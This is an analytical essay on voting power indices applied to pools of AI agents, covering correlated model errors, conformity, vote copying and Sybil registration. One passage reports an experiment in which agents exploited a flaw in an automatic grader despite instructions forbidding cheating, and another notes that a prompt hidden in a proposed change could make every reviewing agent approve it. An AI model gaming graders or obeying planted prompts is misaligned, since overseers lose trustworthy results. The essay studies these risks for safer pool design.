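A large company often resembles an oceanic game, with a few substantial shareholders and many thousands of tiny ones. In 1932 Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means published a study of who controlled large American corporations, based on contests for shareholders' votes, press reports and the opinions of Wall Street brokers. Leech reports in *An Empirical Comparison of the Performance of Classical Power Indices* that they concluded about 20% of the votes was usually enough for *working control*, meaning that a minority holder could dominate the company. The London Stock Exchange's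 listing rules used 30% to define a controlling shareholder.

Cubbin and Leech (1983), in *The Effect of Shareholding Dispersion on the Degree of Control*, also took account of how the other shares were distributed. Their *degree of control* is the probability that the largest shareholder is on the winning side if all the others vote by coin toss. Leech (1999), in *Minority Control*, sets out a normal approximation, which for a simple majority comes to:

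degree of control ≈ Φ(w₁ / √(w₂² + w₃² + … + wₙ²))

Here w₁ is the largest holding and the other terms are the remaining holdings. If the others have one vote each, the formula reduces to Φ(b/√n). A holder of 20% has a degree of control of about 99% when facing 80 holders of 1% each, but about 76% when facing eight holders of 10% each.

Leech applied the power indices to 444 large British companies without a majority shareholder, using ownership records from 1985 and 1986. The records listed every holding above 0.25% of the votes, and Leech combined holdings that belonged to the same family or ultimate owner where possible. The listed holdings covered a median of 66% of the votes. Leech tested two extremes for the unlisted holdings: that they were as large as possible, and that they formed an ocean of infinitesimal holdings. The table uses the first assumption and gives the number of companies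 whose largest shareholder had an index above 0.9.

| Largest holding | Companies | Raw Penrose–Banzhaf above 0.9 | Shapley–Shubik above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 185 | 0 | 0 |
| 10–20% | 125 | 11 | 0 |
| 20–30% | 85 | 32 | 0 |
| 30–40% | 30 | 24 | 0 |
| 40–50% | 19 | 19 | 3 |

Two companies with similar largest holdings show why no fixed percentage of votes can serve as the threshold for control in every company. The largest shareholder had about 22% of the votes in Sun Life and 23% in Liberty. In Sun Life, the next-largest shareholder had 3.5%, and the largest had a raw Penrose–Banzhaf index above 0.99. In Liberty, another shareholder had almost exactly as many votes as the largest, and the largest had an index of about 0.5. The largest shareholder's Shapley–Shubik index differed little between the companies, at 28% in Sun Life and 25% in Liberty.

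Combining large holdings makes a bloc bigger and removes its most important potential rivals. Leech found that in more than three-quarters of the companies, a bloc of the six largest shareholders or fewer would have had a raw index of at least 0.9999. Only 30% of the six-shareholder blocs had a majority of the shares.

The oceanic model can be a poor approximation when the largest holding is small. The largest shareholder in Berisford had 5.8% of the votes. An oceanic calculation with five large holders assigned it all the power, but its raw index in the finite game was only 0.68. The combined vote of a few hundred other voters still varies enough to defeat a holding of that size fairly often.

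Leech concluded that the Banzhaf index fits shareholder control much better than the Shapley–Shubik index. The Banzhaf index is usually close to 1 for holdings above 30%, often close to 1 for holdings between 20% and 30%, and almost never close to 1 for holdings below 15%. This roughly matches what Berle and Means and later practitioners believed. But Leech computed the indices from ownership records and did not observe how often large shareholders won votes. The sample was also not random, because Leech chose companies with detailed ownership data.

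The match also doesn't show that small shareholders vote as if tossing coins. Berle and Means's definition of working control included the ability to attract enough votes from scattered owners to make a majority. If small shareholders tend to side with a large one, p is above one half, and the large shareholder would often win even without an even split among the small ones. Low turnout would also help the large shareholder win.

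### Abstention

Leech's calculations assume that everyone votes, but company meetings often attract few shareholders, and many fund managers with substantial holdings have avoided voting as a matter of policy. Leech expected much smaller holdings to be very powerful in a model where small shareholders abstained.

Suppose a majority of the votes cast decides the result, all b members of the bloc vote the same way, and each of the n other agents votes with probability r, choosing a side by coin toss. The bloc then gets its way with probability of about Φ(b/√(rn)), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With 10,000 other agents and 25% turnout among them, a bloc of 100 gets its way about 98% of the time. At full turnout, a bloc would need 200 members to do as well.

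Abstention helps the bloc even more when the other agents lean against it, because the expected deficit among their votes shrinks in proportion to turnout. If each of the others who votes sides with the bloc with probability 0.45, the bloc needs 1,000 members for an even chance of winning at full turnout, but only 250 at 25% turnout. This assumes that supporters and opponents are equally likely to abstain.

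A minority bloc can also have an outright majority of the votes cast. If the bloc casts all its votes, a share w of the total, and everyone else casts a fraction r of theirs, the bloc has a majority when w > r(1 − w), or equivalently w > r/(1 + r).

| Turnout among the others | Share of all votes that guarantees a majority |
|---|---|
| 100% | more than 50% |
| 50% | more than 33.3% |
| 25% | more than 20% |
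| 10% | more than 9.1% |

If less than a quarter of the other shares vote, a shareholder with 20% wins even when every other voter opposes it. The traditional 20% rule could therefore be roughly right for companies with low turnout.

A powerful bloc may also discourage others from voting. In Leech's example with one holder of 30% and 70 holders of 1%, a small holder can expect to change the result about once in 7,300 votes. If 100 holders had 1% each, each could expect to change it about once in 13. Small holders have little reason to spend time on a vote they almost never affect, but each one that stays away makes the bloc stronger.

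The effect changes if a proposal needs a fixed number of votes in favour, as in the nine-agent pool, because a missing vote then counts as a no. Suppose X's four agents always vote, while each of the other five votes half the time and decides how by tossing a coin. If a release needs a majority of the votes cast, X can pass one 99% of the time. If it needs five votes in favour, X can pass one only 76% of the time, down from 97% at full turnout. X can still block one 99.9% of the time under that rule.

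## Do AI agents vote independently, as the indices assume?

A small bloc is powerful only if the other agents vote like independent coin tosses. Real AI agents rarely do, because they make many of the same mistakes and often follow a majority they can see. However, even copies of one model don't always vote alike.

### The objection from real elections

In *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (2004), Gelman, Katz and Bafumi tested the coin-toss assumption on election results. If voters toss coins, the typical percentage margin between two parties shrinks with the square root of the number of voters. In 2000, California had 38 times as many voters as Vermont, so its typical margin should have been about a sixth of Vermont's. But in presidential elections from 1960 to 2000, state margins shrank only in proportion to n^−0.16, where n is the number of voters. At that rate, California's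 margin would be more than half of Vermont's. Margins in state legislatures, Congress and European national elections also depended much less on the number of voters than coin tossing implies.

Gelman and colleagues attribute the departure from the square-root rule to events such as recessions and scandals, which swing many voters at once. They tested this by shifting every year's national result to 50–50 and reassigning congressional districts to states at random, which removed national, regional and state swings. Margins then shrank in proportion to n^−0.494, almost exactly the n^−0.5 that independent voting predicts.

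Even a weak correlation between votes removes most of a small bloc's advantage. Suppose 10,000 other agents all have the same probability of siding with the bloc, but this probability varies between proposals, with a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of five percentage points. The correlation between any two of their votes is only 0.01. But the number siding with the bloc has a standard deviation of about 500, compared with 50 if they voted independently, and a bloc of 200 agents gets its way on 58% of proposals instead of 98%.

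The objection also affects how much weight to give groups of different sizes. Penrose's square root rule gives the delegate of 400 agents twice the power of the delegate of 100. The election data suggest a ratio of about 3.5 to 1, close to the groups' size ratio of 4 to 1.

### Does an index describe the rule or the voters?

Defenders of the indices reply that an index describes the voting rule and was never meant to predict votes. Felsenthal and Machover (2003) had already given this answer to earlier critics in *A Priori Voting Power*. In 1995 the four largest members of the European Union had ten votes each in its Council of Ministers. The voting rule gave them equal power, but their influence still differed because it also depended on diplomacy and on what each government wanted. To measure only the power that comes from the rule, Felsenthal and Machover ignore everything known about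 the voters and treat all combinations of votes as equally likely.

A laboratory experiment supports this narrower claim. *Standard Voting Power Indices Work* put people in supervised chat rooms designed to remove most political influences other than trading votes. Two standard indices matched the power that blocks of votes gave their holders, while other indices and simple proportionality did not. The experiment doesn't answer Gelman and colleagues, because it removed the shared influences they consider important.

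Their best argument is that treating all voters equally doesn't require treating all combinations of votes as equally likely. A model can give every voter the same role and still allow their votes to be correlated, as Straffin's homogeneity assumption does. The political theorists Ingham and Kolodny also point out that an index based only on the voting rule can't identify a persistent minority. If X and Y always agree in [5; 4, 3, 2] and Z always disagrees with them, Z loses every vote, but all three operators still have a raw Penrose–Banzhaf index of 1/2.

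For a pool of AI agents, the defenders are right when a designer has to choose a rule before knowing which agents will vote. No data about the agents, including which models they run on, could change the fact that Z is a dummy in [7; 4, 3, 2]. Gelman and colleagues are right when someone wants to know how often a particular bloc will get its way, as in most of the calculations for large pools. Their objection also affects design if the designer already knows that most of the agents will run on the same few models, because the agents' shared errors will then be a lasting feature of the pool, and a rule that ignores them will probably work worse than expected.

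### How often do models make the same mistakes?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions. Among the 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. Among the 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

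Other things being equal, this agreement was higher between models from the same company, by 6.6 percentage points in the larger group and 2.2 in the smaller one. In the larger group, it was also 7.6 points higher between models that shared a base architecture. These effects are small compared with the agreement between unrelated models, so using several suppliers solves only part of the problem. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

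Two agents that are both wrong in a yes-or-no vote always agree, so whether agents vote independently depends on how often they are wrong about the same proposals. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured this for nine language models that each judged the same 1,000 items. All nine were right about 290 items and all nine were wrong about 51. Independent errors would have produced less than one unanimous mistake. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60.

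In a pool that votes on releases, errors like these would pass every quota, including unanimity. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* therefore recommends treating unanimous agreement on an ambiguous or novel case as a possible warning sign.

Shared errors can also make agents reject the same good proposals. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which every firm interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. An applicant needed only one firm's approval to get an interview, so this is a vote with a quota of one. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none.

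An agent's vote can also depend on which agent wrote the proposal. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grading model overrated those less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. A reviewer may therefore be worst at finding flaws in code written by a similar model.

### The effective number of votes

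Correlation reduces how much a group's votes reveal about the right answer. If n votes are independent and each has variance σ², their average has variance σ²/n. If every pair of votes has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is larger:

σ² (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

The *effective number of votes* is the number of independent votes whose average would have the same variance:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

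With ρ = 0.5, nine agents count as 9/5 = 1.8 independent votes, and 100 agents count as about 2. Adding agents can never raise the number above 1/ρ.

| Average correlation | 9 agents | 100 agents | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 100 | none |
| 0.01 | 8.3 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The nine models in *Nine Judges* were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) studied stock-trading calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models, and found a correlation of 0.96 between whether one model was right and whether another was. The three models were equivalent to 1.03 independent votes. A majority of the three was right 59.9% of the time, about as often as a single model, but would have been right 64.9% of the time if the models had been independent.

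*Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimated that five models were worth about 1.6 independent evaluations, based on a correlation of about 0.52 between their outputs. This estimate may be too pessimistic because it doesn't use the correlation between their errors, and good models agree partly because they are right.

Agents' votes can be much more correlated than their errors. Suppose half of all proposed changes are safe, and each agent judges 90% of changes correctly, with independent errors. The correlation between two agents' errors is zero, but the correlation between their votes is 0.64, because both usually approve the safe changes and reject the unsafe ones. An estimate based on vote correlation would count nine such agents as about 1.5 independent voters, although they provide nine independent checks.

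### Why shared errors are not shared control

The effective number of votes measures how much evidence the votes provide, not how many agents control the result. Suppose X, Y and Z all use the same model, and their nine agents always make the same mistakes. The pool provides only one vote's worth of evidence, but the operators are still playing [5; 4, 3, 2]. If Y tells its three agents to vote no, the votes of X and Z don't change, and X and Z can still pass the release.

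Conversely, five agents that bind themselves to a private majority vote control the pool as one bloc, even if their errors are completely independent. A high correlation is a reason to look for a common controller, but it doesn't prove there is one.

Shared errors can nevertheless give control to someone who knows how to trigger them. Gradient Institute warns that a single adversarial prompt could cause every agent in a pool to fail at once. If an attacker hides a prompt in a proposed change that makes all nine agents approve it, the attacker determines the outcome despite having no vote. Using several models helps only if the prompt works on too few agents to meet the quota.

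Correlation also changes how often an agent is pivotal. *Unanimously Bullish* models correlated agents by giving them a shared probability of being right, drawn from a beta distribution for each case. The same model can describe yes and no votes. If the two are equally likely overall, the model with a correlation of 1/3 matches Straffin's homogeneity assumption. Each of the nine agents has a 27% chance of being pivotal when votes are independent, 11% when the correlation is 1/3, and 7.5% when it is 0.5.

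Even if agents' errors are independent, each agent may rarely be pivotal. If each of the nine agents is right 90% of the time, the other eight split four to four in fewer than one vote in 200. The Penrose–Banzhaf figure of 27% therefore applies to agents that can't tell a safe change from an unsafe one.

### Following a visible majority

Agents may also vote alike because they can see one another's votes. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024; published in *Science Advances*, August 2026) tested this with groups of up to 1,000 agents in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*. Each agent began with one of two arbitrary opinions, assigned at random. The program then picked one agent at a time, showed it everyone else's current opinion and asked it to choose again, until the agents had chosen about ten times on average. Öz (2026) reports in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone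 Telling Them To* that the agents had no memory of earlier rounds and that the prompts never told them to agree.

For nearly all of the ten models they tested, the probability that an agent chose the first option followed one formula:

P(m) = ½ (tanh(βm) + 1)

Here m is the group's average opinion, from −1 if everyone prefers the second option to 1 if everyone prefers the first. The *majority force*, β, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. If β is 0, agents choose either option with equal probability. If 60% of the group prefers the first option, m is 0.2, and an agent chooses that option 55% of the time when β is 0.5, 60% when β is 1 and 77% when β is 3. A small majority therefore tends to shrink when β is below 1 and grow when β is above 1.

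A group usually becomes unanimous only if its majority force is at least about half the natural logarithm of its size, which is 3.5 for 1,000 agents. For a pool of nine, the threshold is only about 1.1, although the formula is less exact for such small groups. Small pools are therefore particularly likely to become unanimous if agents can see one another's votes.

In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 simulations, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. For most models, the agents' tendency to follow the majority weakened as the group grew. De Marzo and colleagues estimated that the largest group that could agree was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this tendency was still well above the level needed for agreement at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested. More capable models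 generally had higher limits. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may not apply to current ones.

Researchers disagree about what causes the limit. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) reproduced the formula and attributed the limit to how well agents perceive the group's opinion. De Marzo and colleagues found that agents counted almost as well on longer lists, and linked the effect to the social setting of the prompt. If perception is the cause, showing agents a simple tally might let much larger groups reach agreement.

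The experiment had no right answer, so agents might still resist a majority that is clearly wrong. But in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, Dolan (2026) reports that two follow-up studies found signs of models conforming to incorrect answers and adopting unsafe values.

Conformity and shared swings in opinion both correlate agents' votes, but conformity tends to draw other agents towards a small bloc that they can see voting, whereas a shared swing is as likely to go against the bloc as for it. Suppose a bloc of 100 agents always votes yes, and 10,000 others see all the current votes and keep revising their own, with a majority force of 0.9. This force is too weak to produce a consensus by itself, but about 54% of the others would end up voting yes on average, and the bloc would win more than 99% of the time, compared with 84% if the others tossed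 coins.

Hiding votes until everyone has voted prevents this. In the code-review protocol, for example, three agents judge a change without seeing each other's output. The agents can still make the same mistake separately.

### When copies of one model disagree

Copies of one model can also oppose each other, especially when they have different interests. In Hota and Jokinen's *NomicLaw* (2025), agents proposed legal rules and voted on them over five rounds. An agent earned ten points if its own proposal won. When five copies of Llama 2 played together, each voted for its own proposal 87% of the time on average, so their votes usually went to different proposals. Copies of Qwen 3 voted for their own proposals 74% of the time.

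When ten different models played together, self-voting ranged from 3% to 44%. Group size may explain part of the difference from the copies' 87%, since an agent choosing at random would pick its own proposal 20% of the time in a group of five and 10% in a group of ten. But 87% is far above both chance rates. Although the copies shared a model, the scoring gave them a reason to compete, and they did not form a single bloc.

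Copies of a model can also divide when they have the same instructions. Clark describes a 2026 Google DeepMind experiment in *Import AI 472*, an AI research newsletter. In it, 100 agents, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro, tried to solve 71 mathematics problems. Their instructions forbade cheating. They could post on a public board, message each other and read every successful solution in a shared library. After 57 minutes, they had correctly solved 37 problems. One agent then found a flaw in the automatic grader, and within 27 minutes the group had used it to get the other 34 marked as solved.

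DeepMind's researchers sorted the agents by what they did:

- 9% exploited the flaw.
- 5% hesitated at first, then exploited it under competitive pressure.
- 24% refused and objected, for example by reporting the cheating or proposing a fix.
- 62% never noticed the flaw.

Much of the division came from differences in what the agents had seen. But the 38 that knew about the flaw also disagreed, with 14 using it and 24 objecting. These agents had seen different messages and lost different problems to cheating rivals, so the experiment doesn't show how often copies disagree when they have the same information. It was also run only once, and the agents could influence one another.

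The 14 agents got their way because each could submit a solution alone. In effect, every problem had a quota of one, and the objectors had no means of removing a false solution. If the whole group had instead voted by majority on whether to allow the exploit, with the 62 unaware agents tossing coins, the objectors would have won about 90% of the time. The result depended heavily on the rule, even though the agents' opinions were the same in both cases. (DeepMind later studied a jury of agents, covered in a later section.)

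Anderson warns in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that misalignment arising from what agents encounter during a task might be correlated across instances. An operator therefore can't assume that some instances will always object when others misbehave.

### Power indices that include cohesion

If some agents are more likely than others to vote together, a power index can give more weight to the coalitions they form. Pitz and Ferraz (2026), in *Cohesion-Sensitive Power Indices*, assign each coalition S a *cohesion* κ(S), which is a number that is higher when its members are more likely to cooperate. In their version of the Penrose–Banzhaf index, the probability that voter i joins a coalition S of the others is:

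p(S) = κ(S with i)^b / the sum of κ(T with i)^b, over every coalition T of the other voters

Agent i's index is the total probability of the coalitions in which i is pivotal. The exponent b sets how much a coalition's cohesion affects its probability. If b is 0, all coalitions are equally likely and the result is the ordinary raw index. The Shapley–Shubik version also multiplies each coalition's weight by the usual factor for its size.

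Suppose X and Y use one model and Z uses another. We set the cohesion to 1 for each operator alone and for X and Y together, and to 1/3 for any coalition of Z with others. In [5; 4, 3, 2], with b = 1, Z's four possible coalitions have weights of 1, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3. Z is pivotal when it joins X alone or Y alone, so its index is (2/3)/2 = 1/3. X and Y each still have an index of 1/2. These indices match the earlier example, where X and Y shared a probability of voting yes and Z voted independently, but only because we chose 1/3 as the cohesion. If b is 2, Z's index falls to 1/6.

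Pitz and Ferraz give a similar example with parties that hold 45%, 35% and 20% of the votes. Any two can form a majority, so the ordinary index gives each a third of the power. If the two smaller parties are close to each other and far from the largest, the largest party's power falls towards zero as b increases. The size principle similarly predicts that Y and Z would leave X out, but because they would get a larger share of the prize rather than because they are more compatible.

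They also applied the Shapley–Shubik version to the German parliament elected in 2025. The ordinary index gives the AfD, the second-largest party, 23.3% of the power. Weighting coalitions by how close the parties are on a left–right scale reduces this to 22.2%. If the other parties refuse to form any coalition with the AfD, its power falls to zero, even though it has the same number of seats.

Felsenthal and Machover hold that any theory of actual power should reduce to a measure of the voting rule alone when nothing is known about the voters, and these cohesion-sensitive indices do. An analyst can compare them with the ordinary index to see how much of an agent's power comes from the rule and how much from its relations with other agents. A dictator has an index of 1 at any level of cohesion because it needs no partners.

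The main difficulty is choosing values for κ and b. Pitz and Ferraz proved which formulas follow from their axioms, but the axioms don't determine either value. For a pool of AI agents, one could estimate κ from how often each group voted the same way on test proposals. The test would need enough difficult cases, since competent agents agree on easy ones whatever model they use. The estimates could become outdated whenever an operator changed an agent's model or instructions.

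The formula also fits parties forming a government better than agents voting on a release. It uses the cohesion of the coalition that voter i joins but ignores that of the voters outside it. If X and Y run the same model, they are likely to reject a change together as well as approve one together. For a yes-or-no vote, it is therefore probably better to estimate the probability of every combination of votes and calculate from those probabilities how often each agent is pivotal.

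## What happens when an agent can be copied and each copy votes?

An operator can gain control of a pool by running more agents, without persuading anyone. Unlike recruiting, which moves existing votes from one side to the other, copying enlarges the pool by adding new votes and leaves the other operators' votes unchanged. How much control the operator gains depends largely on whether the quota grows too.

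### How many copies does control take?

Suppose operators X, Y and Z start with four, three and two agents. Each agent has one vote, including any new copy, and each operator's agents vote as a bloc. A release needs more than half of all the votes. With nine agents the quota is five, so any two operators can pass a release. If X adds one copy, there are ten agents and the quota rises to six. Y and Z have only five votes between them, so nothing passes without X. If X adds another copy, the quota for 11 agents is still six, and X has six votes, so it can pass a release alone.

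| Copies X adds | Game | X's position | X's Shapley–Shubik index | Index of Y and of Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | [5; 4, 3, 2] | same as Y and Z | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | [6; 5, 3, 2] | veto player | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| 2 | [6; 6, 3, 2] | dictator | 1 | 0 |

Y and Z lose all their power although they keep all their votes.

In general, suppose a bloc has k of the n agents in a pool. It controls a majority vote once it outnumbers the n − k other agents, so it needs n − k + 1 members. It already has k, which leaves:

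copies needed = n − 2k + 1

For X, this is 9 − 8 + 1 = 2. An agent acting alone would need eight copies to outnumber the other eight agents.

Other rules require a fraction q of all votes, such as two-thirds. After adding c copies, the bloc has k + c votes out of n + c, so it needs k + c to be at least q(n + c). Solving for c gives:

copies needed = (qn − k) / (1 − q), rounded up

The divisor is 1 − q because each copy adds one vote to the bloc but also raises the quota by q. Under a two-thirds rule, X needs (6 − 4)/(1/3) = 6 copies, three times as many as under a simple majority, and ends up with 10 of the 15 votes. Under a 90% rule, it needs 41 copies. Under unanimity, no number of copies is enough, because each one raises the quota by a full vote.

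But a higher quota makes blocking easier. The bloc can block by adding enough copies to the pool that the n − k other agents fall short of the quota, which happens when c is more than (n − k)/q − n.

| Who makes the copies | To block, simple majority | To pass, simple majority | To block, two-thirds | To pass, two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (4 agents) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Y (3 agents) | 3 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
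| Z (2 agents) | 5 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| One agent acting alone | 7 | 8 | 4 | 15 |

Copies can also accumulate without any visible effect. Under a simple majority, Z's first four copies change nothing because any two operators can still pass a release. The fifth makes Z a veto player, and the sixth makes it a dictator. Someone monitoring only the power indices would therefore see no change until Z was one copy away from complete control.

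These numbers of copies guarantee a win even if all the other agents vote against the copied agent. If the others vote like independent coin tosses, far fewer copies are enough to win most of the time. A single agent facing 10,000 such voters needs 10,000 copies to be sure of winning, but only 199 to win about 98% of decisions.

Copies also help their operator only when they vote with it, and copies of one model sometimes disagree. Suppose Y and Z oppose a release that X supports, and each of X's two copies independently sides with X 90% of the time. X needs both copies, so it wins 81% of the time. With four copies, it needs only three of them and wins 95% of the time. An operator can therefore make up for occasional disagreement by running more copies.

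If Y responds to X's two copies with two of its own, the game becomes [7; 6, 5, 2], and any two operators can pass a release again. Power is divided as it was before any copying, but the pool has four more agents to run. If Y can afford only one copy, the game is [7; 6, 4, 2] and X keeps a veto. When every copy gets a vote, control therefore tends to go to whoever can pay for the most computing power.

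### When the quota stays the same

Code-review rules usually require a fixed number of approvals, however many reviewers there are. If the nine-agent pool keeps its quota of five after X adds one copy, the game becomes [5; 5, 3, 2]. X alone can now pass a proposal, and so can Y and Z together. This means the game is no longer proper, and the pool could pass contradictory proposals.

Both main power indices give X the same value whether the quota stays at five or rises to six, just as they did for quotas of four and six in the original pool. But the copy lets X pass proposals alone if the quota is five, and only block them if it is six.

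Under a fixed quota, bloc X can pass a proposal alone by adding one copy, Y by adding two and Z by adding three. But no number of copies lets X block a proposal that Y and Z support, because they still have the five votes it needs. Copying therefore increases a bloc's power to pass proposals but never gives it a veto. This is a poor arrangement for a pool that guards releases. If the pool grew to 50 agents, ten separate groups of five could each approve a change that the other 45 rejected.

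A quota that adjusts to the pool's size also has a weakness, because somebody has to decide which agents count towards it. Suppose X registers nine extra agents that never vote. The pool then has 18 members and a quota of ten, so the nine original agents can't pass anything even if they all agree. Basing the quota on votes cast would prevent this, but a small bloc could then win whenever turnout was low.

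### The paradox of new members

A new member can also increase the power of an operator that doesn't control it. In *Power and size*, Brams and Affuso (1976) found that a voter may gain power when others join, which they called the *paradox of new members*.

In one example, three voters have three, two and two votes, and four votes are enough to win. Any two voters can win together, so each has a Shapley–Shubik index of 1/3. A fourth voter then joins with one vote, which raises the majority to five and changes the game from [4; 3, 2, 2] to [5; 3, 2, 2, 1]. The largest voter can still win with either of the voters who have two votes. Those two have only four votes between them, so they now need the newcomer to win without the largest voter.

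The largest voter's new index is the probability that it is pivotal when the four voters join in random order. It is pivotal when it joins third, which happens in a quarter of the orderings, and when it joins second after anyone but the newcomer, which happens in another sixth. Its index rises from 1/3 to 1/4 + 1/6 = 5/12. The index of each voter with two votes falls to 1/4, and the newcomer's is 1/12. The largest voter's raw Penrose–Banzhaf index also rises, from 1/2 to 5/8, so its gain is not just a larger share of a fixed total.

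The same thing happens in the pool of nine. If an independent operator W joins with one agent, the game becomes [6; 4, 3, 2, 1], which has the same pattern of winning coalitions. X's index rises from 1/3 to 5/12, although X has no more votes than before and cannot win with W alone, since together they have five votes, one short of the quota. X may therefore want to help W join. It would gain more by secretly controlling W's agent, which would raise its index to 2/3.

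The result again depends heavily on what happens to the quota. If the quota was already six and stays there when W joins, X loses its veto and its index falls from 2/3 to 5/12.

Drouvelis, Montero and Sefton (2009), in *Gaining Power through Enlargement*, tested the paradox on 160 students, who bargained in small groups over how to divide 120 points. In each round, the computer picked one member's proposal at random and the group voted on it. In theory, the voter with three votes would average 40 points in [4; 3, 2, 2] and 44.75 in [5; 3, 2, 2, 1]. Average earnings were close to these values and changed in the predicted direction.

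The reason seems to be that the largest voter was harder to leave out once the newcomer joined. Minimal winning coalitions without the largest voter formed in 24% of games before the newcomer joined and 12% afterwards. However, the students were dividing a prize, so the experiment is better evidence about bargaining than about votes on whether a release is safe.

Brams and Affuso also found cases of the paradox in real institutions, including the US Electoral College and the European Community's Council of Ministers. When Greece joined the Community in 1981, the existing members kept the same number of votes, and the percentage required to pass a decision did not change. According to Drouvelis and colleagues, Brams and Affuso later showed that Luxembourg's power index had nevertheless increased.

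### Choosing which agents to admit

Whoever decides which agents may join a pool could use these effects deliberately. The computer scientist Jörg Rothe and co-authors study this as *control by adding players*. Given a game, a list of candidates with their weights, and a limit on how many can join, the task is to determine whether adding some of the candidates would raise a particular player's power. In other versions, the goal is to lower that player's power, keep it the same, prevent it from rising, or prevent it from falling. For example, Poland might insist that Germany's power not increase when Ukraine joins the European Union.

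In *Control by Adding Players to Change or Maintain the Shapley-Shubik*, Kaczmarek and Rothe proved that all these versions are NP^PP-complete for both main power indices. PP is a class of problems about whether more than half of a set of possibilities have some property. Comparing a player's power in two games is as hard as any problem in PP. NP^PP adds a search for a suitable selection of players. Choosing up to ten players from 30 candidates allows about 53 million selections, and checking each one means calculating a power index. *Control by Deleting Players from Weighted Voting Games Is NP^PP-Complete* (2025) proves a similar result about removing players, for the Penrose–Banzhaf index.

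These results do not protect against copying, because they concern the worst case. The proof for adding players uses candidates with carefully chosen, very large weights. If every copy has one vote, all selections of the same size are equivalent, and X can find by subtraction that it needs two copies.

### Mass registration on Moltbook

In practice, an operator may be able to add far more than two agents. Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote on one another's posts, opened in late January 2026. Researchers at the security company Wiz soon gained access to its database, and Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the site had 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents per owner. Anyone could register millions of agents with a simple loop, and the site had no way to check whether an agent was an AI or a person running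 a script.

Some owners may have had far more agents than the average. *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Gal Nagli, a Wiz researcher, said he had directed his agent to register a million accounts. *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Nagli could do this within minutes. If those accounts were all part of the 1.5 million, the other owners had about 30 agents each, and Nagli would have been a dictator in a majority vote of all registered accounts.

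Votes on Moltbook affected the standing of posts and agents but did not decide any proposals. The Decoder's *Moltbook, the thriving social network for AI agents* describes researchers who easily evaded a rule of one agent per human and used several accounts to upvote their own posts. The case is therefore good evidence of how easy it can be to create voters, but not of anyone gaining control of a decision.

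Moltbook also shows why an adjustable quota is hard to set. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) reports that the homepage count eventually exceeded 2.8 million agents, and that linking an agent to a human was optional. But *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026), which analysed more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments, found only about 185,000 active agents. They could not have passed a proposal that needed votes from half of all registered agents. If the quota had instead been half of the active agents, one person could have used a script to create enough agents to outvote the rest.

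Reid and colleagues cite Moltbook as evidence of identity fabrication, and use the term *Sybil attack* for an agent that poses as many separate parties. But the figures don't prove that most owners were pretending, because someone can openly run 88 agents. If each agent gets a vote, an owner can gain votes by making many copies of an agent, whether or not the owner hides it.

Suspected fake identities are also common among reviewers in ERC-8004, a blockchain system in which AI agents receive ratings. Its only built-in defence against self-review bars an agent's registered owner or operator from rating it, but they can easily use another account. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) looked for reviewers whose accounts shared funding sources, and flagged 73.5% of reviewers on the Ethereum blockchain, 59.2% on BSC and 90.6% on Base. Removing the suspect reviews left 77.9% of the affected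 agents on BSC and 86.8% on Base with no valid ratings. Shared funding is only indirect evidence of a common controller, so the flagged accounts may include some genuine reviewers.

### One vote per mind

A pool's designer can refuse to give copies a vote. That would be harder to justify if AI systems had a moral claim to political equality. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider *digital minds*, machine minds with interests that matter in their own right. With enough hardware, people could copy such minds quickly and exactly, so population growth that would take humans centuries might take a fraction of a human lifetime. If every mind had one vote, digital minds could become an overwhelming majority and gain control of taxes, welfare payments and property law.

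Shulman and Bostrom conclude that a society would have to compromise some widely accepted principle. It could favour humans over digital minds with an equal moral claim, or restrict the copying of digital minds. The same restriction on humans would violate reproductive freedom.

They suggest judging any restriction by whether people would accept it for humans with the same abilities. They expect that if humans could duplicate themselves, constitutions would change so that elections didn't depend on who could afford the most "voting-clones". For instance, people who made duplicates might have to share their own vote with them. A similar rule for digital minds would not discriminate against them, since it would apply to anyone who could make copies. Under such a rule, X's weight would stay at four however many copies it ran.

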